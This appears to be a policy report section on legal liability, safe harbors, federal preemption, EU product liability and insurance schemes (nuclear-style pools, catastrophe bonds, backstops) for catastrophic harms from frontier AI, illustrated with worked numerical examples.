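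The analysis called this "near total immunity". In its example, a company buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, since ignorance would make intent harder to prove.

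Consumer lawyers argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts already consider whether a defendant followed good industry standards. A developer could cite the certifier's standards in its defense if they were good, they said, and victims shouldn't lose their rights because of bad ones. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet also opposed the bill, partly because they thought its terms were vague and it shut industry out of the certifying bodies.

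The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence. That version stalled in committee in May, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

A rewritten SB 813 became law in September 2026 without a liability shield. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to develop, by 2028, criteria for approving auditors, but does not require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, which is close to how the consumer lawyers said courts would treat audits anyway.

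California has also protected claims by law. According to GovBuddy's *AB 316*, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it can still dispute causation or blame others.

### The case for and against safe harbors

A developer that wants to be careful now has to guess what a jury will consider reasonable, perhaps years later and after something has gone wrong. With a safe harbor, it would know in advance. A safe harbor would also give developers a reason to accept outside audits that no law requires. Academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency.

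Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a liability shield narrows a developer's incentives. A developer that faces liability gains from any precaution that saves it more than it costs, but a shielded developer gains only from whatever keeps the shield in place.

The hypothetical developer from the previous section has $20 billion in assets and a 2% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Suppose it can lower that chance by 0.2 percentage points with safety tests that cost $100 million a year, and by 0.5 points with better containment that costs $50 million.

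| Legal rule | What the developer buys | Yearly probability of the accident | Precautions plus expected harm, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no shield | Containment | 1.5% | $1.55 billion |
| Shield for developers that run the tests | Tests | 1.8% | $1.90 billion |
| Shield for developers that do both | Both | 1.3% | $1.45 billion |

Without a shield, containment saves the developer $0.1 billion in expected damages, twice its cost. The tests save only $0.04 billion, so the developer skips them. If the tests alone earn a shield, the developer buys them to escape liability altogether. It then has no financial reason to improve containment, which leaves society worse off, as Weil fears.

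In the last row, however, the shield saves the developer so much that the developer buys both precautions, including the tests it would otherwise skip. A safe harbor can therefore do better than liability when a developer can't pay for the full harm, provided its standard includes the precautions that matter. Meeting that condition is difficult in a field where the important precautions change every few months, and harder still if developers choose and pay the auditors whose certificates earn the shield.

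A weaker safe harbor would do less harm if the standard turned out to be bad. Weil reports that Connecticut's new pilot program will let certification help a company in court without shielding it entirely. But a developer has less reason to seek a certificate that offers only modest protection.

### A shield for the largest disasters

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the largest harms. It covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not have been liable if it had published safety protocols and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, according to PPC Land. OpenAI supported it, according to a Wired report reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

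A careless developer could therefore have had to compensate 99 injured people but not 100. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses nearly the same threshold to make liability stricter instead. The Illinois shield would also have been easy to qualify for. According to BillTrack50, a developer could have satisfied the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

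Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when their models caused children injury or severe emotional distress. In July Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires leading developers to submit their safety frameworks to annual outside audits (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

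### Would a federal AI law block injury suits?

A federal preemption law could remove liability even if it never mentions lawsuits. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to a critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the ban would have blocked wrongful death cases as well as state AI rules, because the Supreme Court counts injury suits as a way of "regulating".

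In March 2026, the White House sought a more direct shield by urging Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In framework language quoted by Fox News, it also sought to stop states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. That protection is close to what the gun law provides, and it is hard to reconcile with the administration's argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

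The congressional drafts have mostly been more favorable to injured people. A House discussion draft in June, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Critics worried mainly about state safety statutes. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, promised in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), issued with the draft, that the bill would preserve remedies under common law (judge-made law), including product liability claims.

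The FRONTIER Act, the draft's successor, contains no such express promise about common-law claims. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still enforce "generally applicable" laws that don't target AI developers. Negligence law applies to everyone, so most injury suits would probably survive.

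A suit in one of the three areas would be more vulnerable to preemption. Suppose a plaintiff argues that a developer should have warned the public about a dangerous capability. The developer could reply that a verdict against it would create a new disclosure obligation. The bill preempts any "other requirement" of this kind, and in *Riegel* the Supreme Court held that a state's "requirements" normally include its common-law duties. A clause preserving common-law claims would help the plaintiff but might not save the suit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag despite such a clause, because the suit conflicted with a federal rule that let carmakers choose among safety devices.

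One Senate proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but expressly preserve common law, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft, which would create a federal duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. A federal duty could help victims if they can sue to enforce it and keep their state claims. But victims would again depend on officials if the duty replaces those claims and only a federal agency can enforce it.

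### What changes in the European Union

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, laws that each member country has to write into its national law. Both would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but only one was adopted.

The proposed AI Liability Directive covered claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Victims can still bring fault-based claims, but under rules that differ between countries and without the directive's help.

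The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which American courts have mostly declined to do. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

Someone with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causation when the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult, if the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim, and contracts can't exclude liability. If the developer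 is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the product's importer or the developer's authorized representative in the EU.

The directive covers a much narrower range of losses. Only individuals can claim, for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property, or lost data that they didn't use professionally. If a defective AI agent wiped a family's laptop, the family could claim for its lost photos, but a company could not use the directive to recover the cost of its ruined servers. The directive also excludes discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial losses, though national law may cover some of these.

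Victims still depend on their national legislatures. If a country is late in adopting the new rules, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

For frontier AI, the largest gap may be a defense that the new directive carries over from the old one. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Following industry practice isn't enough, because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere. But a developer could still escape liability for a dangerous flaw that researchers don't yet know how to find. Member countries are allowed to remove the defense, so whether the developer is liable can depend on where the victim sues.

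## Can insurance cover harms that would bankrupt a developer?

A liability insurer agrees to pay the damages its customer owes, up to a fixed limit. If the law required every frontier developer to carry this insurance, victims could still collect from the insurer after the developer ran out of money. The developer would also pay for part of the risk in advance through its premium, even though it could never afford the full damages from an accident.

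The hypothetical developer from the earlier sections has $20 billion in assets and a 2% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $0.5 billion a year would halve that chance but, under strict liability, save the developer only $0.2 billion a year in expected damages. Suppose a statute requires the developer to carry $40 billion of insurance for damages beyond its assets, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

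| Yearly cost to the developer | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of its own assets | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Insurance premium | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |

The precaution is now worth more to the developer than it costs, so the developer buys it, provided that doing so lowers its premium. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the developer saves $0.2 billion, as before, and skips the precaution. The premium has to fall by at least $0.3 billion, three-quarters of what the insurer saves. The insurer therefore needs a way to check whether the developer has taken the precaution, and insurers' record on this in other industries is mixed.

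The developer would be unlikely to buy this policy voluntarily, because it would cost at least $0.8 billion a year and mainly protect victims. The developer would lose all its assets in the accident with or without it. Companies normally insure the assets they stand to lose, which can make them less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. For example, if a policy with a fixed premium covered the full $100 billion of damages, this developer would keep its assets after the accident, so the precaution would save it no money.

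*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives another reason for an insurance mandate. The most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, and a premium makes them pay a certain cost now instead of a very uncertain one later.

Some real developers are much richer than the one in the example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026, although it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. For such a company, compulsory insurance would matter mainly in accidents larger than the example's.

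### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The industry still uses them. They fall into three groups:

- **Actuarial:** losses occur at random, the largest possible loss is bearable, insurers can estimate the average loss and how often losses happen, and the customer doesn't know far more about the risk than the insurer does.
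- **Market:** premiums are high enough for the insurer and affordable for the customer, and the policy's limits are acceptable to both.
- **Societal:** the insurance is legal and consistent with public policy.

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three criteria, had significant problems with five and passed one. CSIS's discussion gives the three failures as maximum possible loss, average loss and unequal information, but its summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The assessment covered businesses that use AI. A catastrophe caused by a frontier developer would be even harder to insure, since none has happened yet and the damage has no obvious upper limit.

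Insurers usually set prices from records of past claims. But AI claims are few and vary enormously in size, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's bad advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Collecting more claims may not help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a claims record soon describes obsolete systems. The paper recommends that insurers use tests of the current system's performance instead.

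An insurer also can't easily see how its customers use AI. In a mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, most answers rested on opinion because insurers collected little data on AI use. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five claimed a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Jia and colleagues found that demand for AI cover was higher among firms with greater exposure and worse past failures. An insurer that can't tell these firms from safer ones will charge both the same, and the safer firms may then decide the policy isn't worth buying, a problem called adverse selection. Mandatory insurance would keep safer developers from dropping out, but the insurer still wouldn't know what to charge each developer.

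The hardest problem is that one AI failure could hit many policyholders at once. Take an insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects about 100 claims a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never face more than 140 claims, so $140 million is almost always enough to pay them. Now suppose every customer uses the same model, and the only danger is a defect with a 1% yearly chance of hitting them all. The average yearly loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Trout and colleagues strongly favor AI insurance, but they report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, and they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at these suppliers for now.

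Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday business losses. But the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature, and a market that covers faulty chatbots may still be unable to cover a $100 billion accident.

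### What developers can buy now

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common, and they generally cover losses from it without mentioning it. Trout and colleagues call this "silent coverage" and say that it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI agents and that insurers haven't charged for it. But customers can't assume a policy covers a harm just because it doesn't mention it. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

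Insurers are preparing to withdraw coverage for AI-related damage. By April 2026 state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurers filed these requests that year. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose coverage just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. Insurers may not use the exclusions even if they are approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

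Specialist insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly, but with low limits. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work at AIUC, think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data, standards and testing.

The best-known figure for a frontier developer's insurance cover is OpenAI's. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though Semafor noted that the amount was disputed. In the worked example, that much cover would raise the value of the precaution by only $3 million a year.

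A year later, Anthropic's filing to go public suggested that the problem remained. The company warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026) and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement. Anthropic also disclosed that it had promised to cover other parties' losses without limit (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

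EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly explored captives, which are insurers that a company owns and funds. A captive can make claims easier to manage, but it doesn't increase what victims can collect unless it buys cover from outside insurers. If the developer in the example moved $5 billion into a captive, it would still have $20 billion in total.

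### How the nuclear industry did it

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover a reactor accident at any price utilities could afford. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 got around this by combining several sources of money. It now works in three steps:

1. **Individual cover.** The operator of each large reactor site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance.
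2. **Retrospective charges.** If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator in the country owes up to about $158 million for each of its large reactors, whoever caused the accident. The operators can spread the payments over several years. With about 95 reactors, this raises roughly $15 billion.
3. **Liability cap.** Nobody in the industry owes anything beyond the total of about $16 billion. Congress has promised to decide after such an accident how to compensate the remaining victims, but it hasn't set money aside.

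The 1957 act put $500 million of public funds on top of $60 million of private insurance. In 1975 Congress began to replace the public share with charges on operators, who have never had to pay them. The most serious US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. Japan's government expects the 2011 Fukushima disaster to cost more than 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion), and a disaster like that would far exceed the American cap.

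Europe's minimums for nuclear liability coverage are lower. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists three layers of coverage under the Paris Convention: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states jointly.

Retrospective charges let an industry promise a large sum without holding the money in reserve. They would be harder to use in AI, where only a few companies could pay them. Raising $15 billion from five frontier developers would require $3 billion from each. Several could afford that today, but a catastrophe might destroy confidence in the whole industry and make it hard for them to raise money just as the charges came due.

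*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. CSIS thinks the comparison has limits. Reactors are at known sites, a single federal agency monitors them, and an accident damages one region. A defective AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator, and lawyers might argue for years over whether the losses came from one event or many.

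### Trout's version for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal applies the nuclear system to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the kind of infrastructure affected.

Developers would be strictly liable for these events. They would also be exclusively liable, so victims could sue only the developer, not the businesses using its model. Exclusive liability would reduce litigation and keep insurers from paying under many policies for the same event, but it would give businesses using the model less reason to be careful. Trout replies that developers are usually best placed to prevent this kind of harm, especially as models become more autonomous.

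Trout would cap developers' liability and require them to insure against it. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If the legal cap is well above the developer's assets and insurance covers the difference, victims can collect more than they would under unlimited liability without insurance. In the worked example, a $60 billion cap backed by $40 billion of insurance would triple what victims could collect. Trout doubts that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly make them scale back their activity.

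He also expects insurers to pool their money, as American nuclear insurers do, because no single company could carry the risk. But pooling can't create capacity that the industry doesn't have, and a $200 billion policy would be more than 600 times OpenAI's reported cover. The 2026 report by Trout and colleagues sketches a smaller scheme, which CSIS describes as about $500 million of private cover followed by an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions. The upper end of that range would approach the $40 billion in the example.

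### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have more money than insurers and can take on some of the same risks. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

With a catastrophe bond, the developer sets up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets, and pays the investors a high yearly return. If no catastrophe occurs before the bond matures, they get their money back. If a defined catastrophe does occur, some or all of the money goes to pay for the damage. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

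A bond's terms must define the event that releases the money. A court judgment is an accurate trigger but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system autonomously gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but it is hard to choose measurements that reliably identify a catastrophe. Using total AI-related losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which company is to blame, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because one company's accident would trigger payments from everyone's bonds. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for instance by moving the money into escrow after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

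Each developer's payments would vary according to an independent index of its safety practices, to keep an incentive for safety. Nobody has built such an index yet, although several organizations already test models for dangerous capabilities.

These bonds would be expensive. Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average and demand an extra four to six times that for bearing an unfamiliar risk:

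*2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year*

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think this could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same prices, the $40 billion of cover in the worked example would cost $4 billion to $5.6 billion a year, at least five times the premium in the table.

Investors may also dislike AI catastrophe bonds because an AI catastrophe would probably send technology shares down on the same day. Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because a disaster such as a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market. Reti and Weil suggest that investors bet against technology shares to balance the risk. They add that if nobody bought AI catastrophe bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed.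 But investors might also stay away because they have no data, so an unsold bond would be weak evidence of danger.

### A federal backstop

A backstop is a public promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the federal government to sharing the insurers' losses.

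Under the current terms, the Treasury secretary must first certify an attack as terrorism, and insured losses must exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the program covers. The government pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. It can recover some of its money through a surcharge on policyholders, but it charges insurers nothing in advance.

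A similar backstop for AI would compensate victims but wouldn't necessarily make developers more careful. If the government provided the $40 billion of cover in the example for free, the precaution would again save the developer only $0.2 billion a year. Trout and colleagues warn that the terrorism program works as a subsidy, and CSIS says they cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. CSIS would therefore use public money only as a last resort, after an industry-funded layer runs out, and would wait for better data on losses before setting the amounts.

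CSIS also wants the statute to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack counted as an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake. They settled in January 2024, a day before the case was due to reach New Jersey's highest court. Official certification has problems too, as when the Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as terrorism under the act.

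### What would still go unpaid

Even a generous combination of these proposals would leave a large gap. Suppose the hypothetical developer causes its $100 billion accident and uses up its own $20 billion. Private insurance pays $0.5 billion, catastrophe bonds pay $5 billion and an industry pool pays $30 billion. Without public money, victims would still be about $45 billion short. Only about $0.3 billion of that outside money resembles coverage that a frontier developer is known to have bought.

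Insurance would not cover some losses, however large the policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that existing policies commonly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the likeliest forms of an AI catastrophe. Liability insurance also pays only what the customer legally owes. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown, and most people who lost work or business as a result would have no claim against anyone. If a catastrophe killed much of humanity, a payout would do little good, so insurance could help only by making such a catastrophe less likely.

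### What insurance needs from government

Compulsory insurance depends on a liability rule. If a legislature grants developers immunity or a court rejects the claims, the insurer owes nothing and the premium no longer reflects the danger. A legislature must also pass the insurance mandate and specify what the policy must cover. Without that specification, a developer could comply by buying a cheap policy full of exclusions, like those state commissioners have been approving.

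After that, an official must check that each developer stays insured, and courts must make insurers pay. Insurance regulators have to make sure that the insurers could survive a catastrophe. This is harder than it is for car insurance, because an insurer of frontier AI might collect premiums for decades without a major claim and then owe more than it has ever earned. If its reserves were too small, the insurer would be unable to pay, just as the developer would have been. Regulators would also have to let insurers charge unsafe developers more than safe ones.

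A government backstop requires public money and repeated votes. Congress let the terrorism insurance program lapse at the end of 2014 and revived it 12 days later. It has extended the Price-Anderson Act to 2065, though a future Congress could change the terms. Without a backstop, the commitment problem returns, because a government is unlikely to leave thousands of injured people unpaid after a catastrophe and would probably rescue them without having set money aside. Insurers and developers know this in advance and may prepare less.

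The most immediate difficulty with an insurance mandate is that it could require more cover than insurers will sell. If Congress required $40 billion of cover next year and insurers offered only $300 million, no frontier developer could legally operate. Some people who fear catastrophe would welcome that result. Lawmakers who didn't intend to stop AI development would have to either lower the requirement to the amount insurers offered or have the government cover the rest, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1957.

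## Do insurers make the firms they cover safer?

In the worked example, the developer buys the $0.5 billion precaution under compulsory insurance only because the insurer notices the precaution and halves the premium. Real insurers look for precautions and lower premiums for them in some industries, but make little effort to in others.

Insurers have good reasons to try to make the firms they cover safer. Once an insurer has sold a policy, preventing an accident saves it the cost of the claim. Lower losses also let it undercut its rivals and hold less capital in reserve.

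### What an insurer can do

Price is the most familiar tool insurers use to encourage safety. Drivers pay more after a crash, and American nuclear insurers adjust premiums using an engineering rating. An insurer can also make the customer pay the first part of any loss, so that the customer still has a financial reason to avoid one.

Insurers also set conditions for coverage. Many cyber insurers require a company's staff to log in with more than a password. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect power plants, and some car insurers record how customers drive. An insurer can refuse to pay a claim if the customer has broken the policy's terms.

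An insurer's harshest tool is refusing to sell a policy, which works badly if another insurer will sell one. In 1781, the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, stopped covering houses with trees in front because the trees got in firefighters' way. Within a few years, Philadelphians who wanted to keep their trees had founded a rival insurer.

Insurers can also make a whole industry safer by paying for research or lobbying for stricter rules. Car insurers did both when they funded crash tests and campaigned for compulsory airbags. This pays best for an insurer with a large share of the market, since a small one would mostly be helping its competitors.

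### Why it can go wrong

Insurance also weakens people's reasons to be careful. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* counts insurance as good for safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this moral hazard. Trout works at AIUC, the specialist AI insurance company, though he says AIUC did not fund the research.

On this view, insurance can't make a firm safer if the firm already pays for all the harm it does, and may make it less careful. Insurers can help when a firm was already careless before it was insured, for example because it had too few assets to pay for its accidents.

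Competition can also make insurers less demanding. A thorough safety assessment costs money and annoys the customer, who can go to an insurer with a shorter application form.

A liability insurer loses money when a court holds its customer liable, not whenever the customer does harm. It therefore has reason to hire lawyers instead of safety engineers if lawyers can reduce the expected damages for less money. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh (2015), who found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on creating a healthy workplace.

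### Car insurance

Some of the best statistics on these effects come from compulsory car insurance, and they aren't encouraging. Cohen and Dehejia, who found more deaths under no-fault laws, also studied the many states that made insurance compulsory between 1970 and 1998. They used the new laws to isolate drivers who bought insurance only because their state began to require it, since people who choose to buy insurance may drive differently from people who don't, which would skew a simple comparison.

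Laws requiring drivers to carry insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9%. Each one-point reduction led to roughly 2% more road deaths, which suggests that the newly insured drivers took less care.

Multiplying these figures implies that the laws raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia estimated the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no consistent change. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully and offset some of the harm. That is plausible, but the 2% figure then rests on statistical assumptions rather than an observed rise in deaths. A later study, *On the Road Again*, found an association in the same direction as the 2% figure, with death rates tending to be higher when states raised the minimum amount of insurance between 1982 and 2006.

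For most of these years, car insurers knew little about how their customers drove day to day. Monitoring seems to change the result. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied drivers who let their insurer track them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and Trout reports that those who did became 30% safer still. Because these drivers volunteered, drivers forced to accept monitoring might respond less.

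Insurers' crash tests and lobbying may have saved many lives in ways these studies don't measure. American deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the 20th century, but better roads, seat belt laws and emergency medicine also contributed.

### Cyber insurance

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the market for insurance against cyberattacks. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

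Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that cyber insurers did not make the firms they cover safer. The market grew, but most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Insurers mainly assess customers with long questionnaires, which miss a lot. For example, a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. The surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

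Insurers can't always learn from their claims records which safeguards work. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack. These lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the record helps someone sue.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do no better, except with visible and frequent accidents such as self-driving car crashes. They want the government to require safety tests, audits and incident reports instead.

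Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved by scanning customers' systems continuously and agreeing on a few security measures to require. He also thinks AI is easier to test than many risks, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor.

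Trout adds that even crude pricing can discourage a company from taking on too much risk. Suppose the developer in the worked example could earn another $0.1 billion a year by deploying its model more widely, but this would raise the yearly probability of the accident from 2% to 2.2% and expected harm by $0.2 billion. Without insurance, the developer would bear only $0.04 billion of that increase, so it would go ahead. An insurer that charged by the scale of deployment would add $0.08 billion to the premium, bringing the developer's extra cost to $0.12 billion and making the expansion unprofitable. Such pricing works even if the insurer knows nothing about the developer's safeguards, but it gives the developer no reason to improve them.

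Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. This shows that insurers charge enough in total, which Schwarcz and Wolff accept, but not that insured companies suffer fewer attacks. Finding out whether they do would require comparing them with similar uninsured companies, which neither side's essays do. Both sides agree that lawyers have sometimes suppressed useful information and that the law should require more disclosure.

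### Fire and nuclear power

Fire insurers have a better reputation. A homeowner who builds in brick gets nothing for also protecting the neighbors, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every fire prevented. The Contributionship encouraged brick construction and helped improve firefighters' equipment. When electricity brought new fire hazards in the late 19th century, insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products and certified the safe ones.

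Certification let insurers check safety by looking for a label instead of testing the wiring themselves. A certified lamp stays the same for years, while an AI developer may change its model every few months. The evidence that insurers reduced fires is mostly historical, and fire departments and building codes were improving at the same time.

Nuclear power is the example that advocates of AI insurance rely on most. Nuclear insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents. According to Trout, critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, in significant part because of insurers. He also reports that in the 1970s insurers put the yearly chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. The insurers' estimate proved closer, although only a handful of serious accidents support this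 comparison.

But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also keeps its own inspectors at nuclear plants, and the industry set up its own oversight body after the Three Mile Island accident. The fall in incidents therefore can't show how much insurers contributed, or whether they could have contributed as much without a capable regulator.

### When the insurer can't see the precaution

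If the hypothetical developer can't prove to the insurer that it has taken the precaution, the premium won't fall. The precaution then saves the developer only $0.2 billion a year, so the developer skips it.

The insurer has to check for the precaution before an accident, because threatening to reject the claim if the precaution was later found missing would have no effect. The policy pays for damages beyond the developer's own assets, and the accident would already have cost the developer everything it had. If the insurer refused to pay, the victims would lose $40 billion and the developer would be no worse off.

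An audit can work without being perfect. Let *s* be the chance that a developer with the precaution passes the audit, and *f* the chance that a developer without it passes. If passing cuts the premium by $0.4 billion, then taking the precaution saves the developer:

*$0.2 billion + (s − f) × $0.4 billion*

The developer saves more than the precaution's $0.5 billion cost only if *s − f* is more than 0.75, where *s* is the share of careful developers that pass the audit and *f* is the share of careless ones that pass. An audit that passes 95% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones would be good enough, but one that passes 30% of careless developers would not. If the audit is a questionnaire that any developer can fill in favorably, *s* equals *f* and the developer skips the precaution.

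The insurer also needs to know that the precaution works, and catastrophes are too rare to show this. Over ten years, five developers without the precaution would cause an average of one catastrophe, and five with it would cause an average of 0.5. If near misses were ten times as common, the averages would be ten and five, and the insurer could learn much more from the difference, though still not with certainty.

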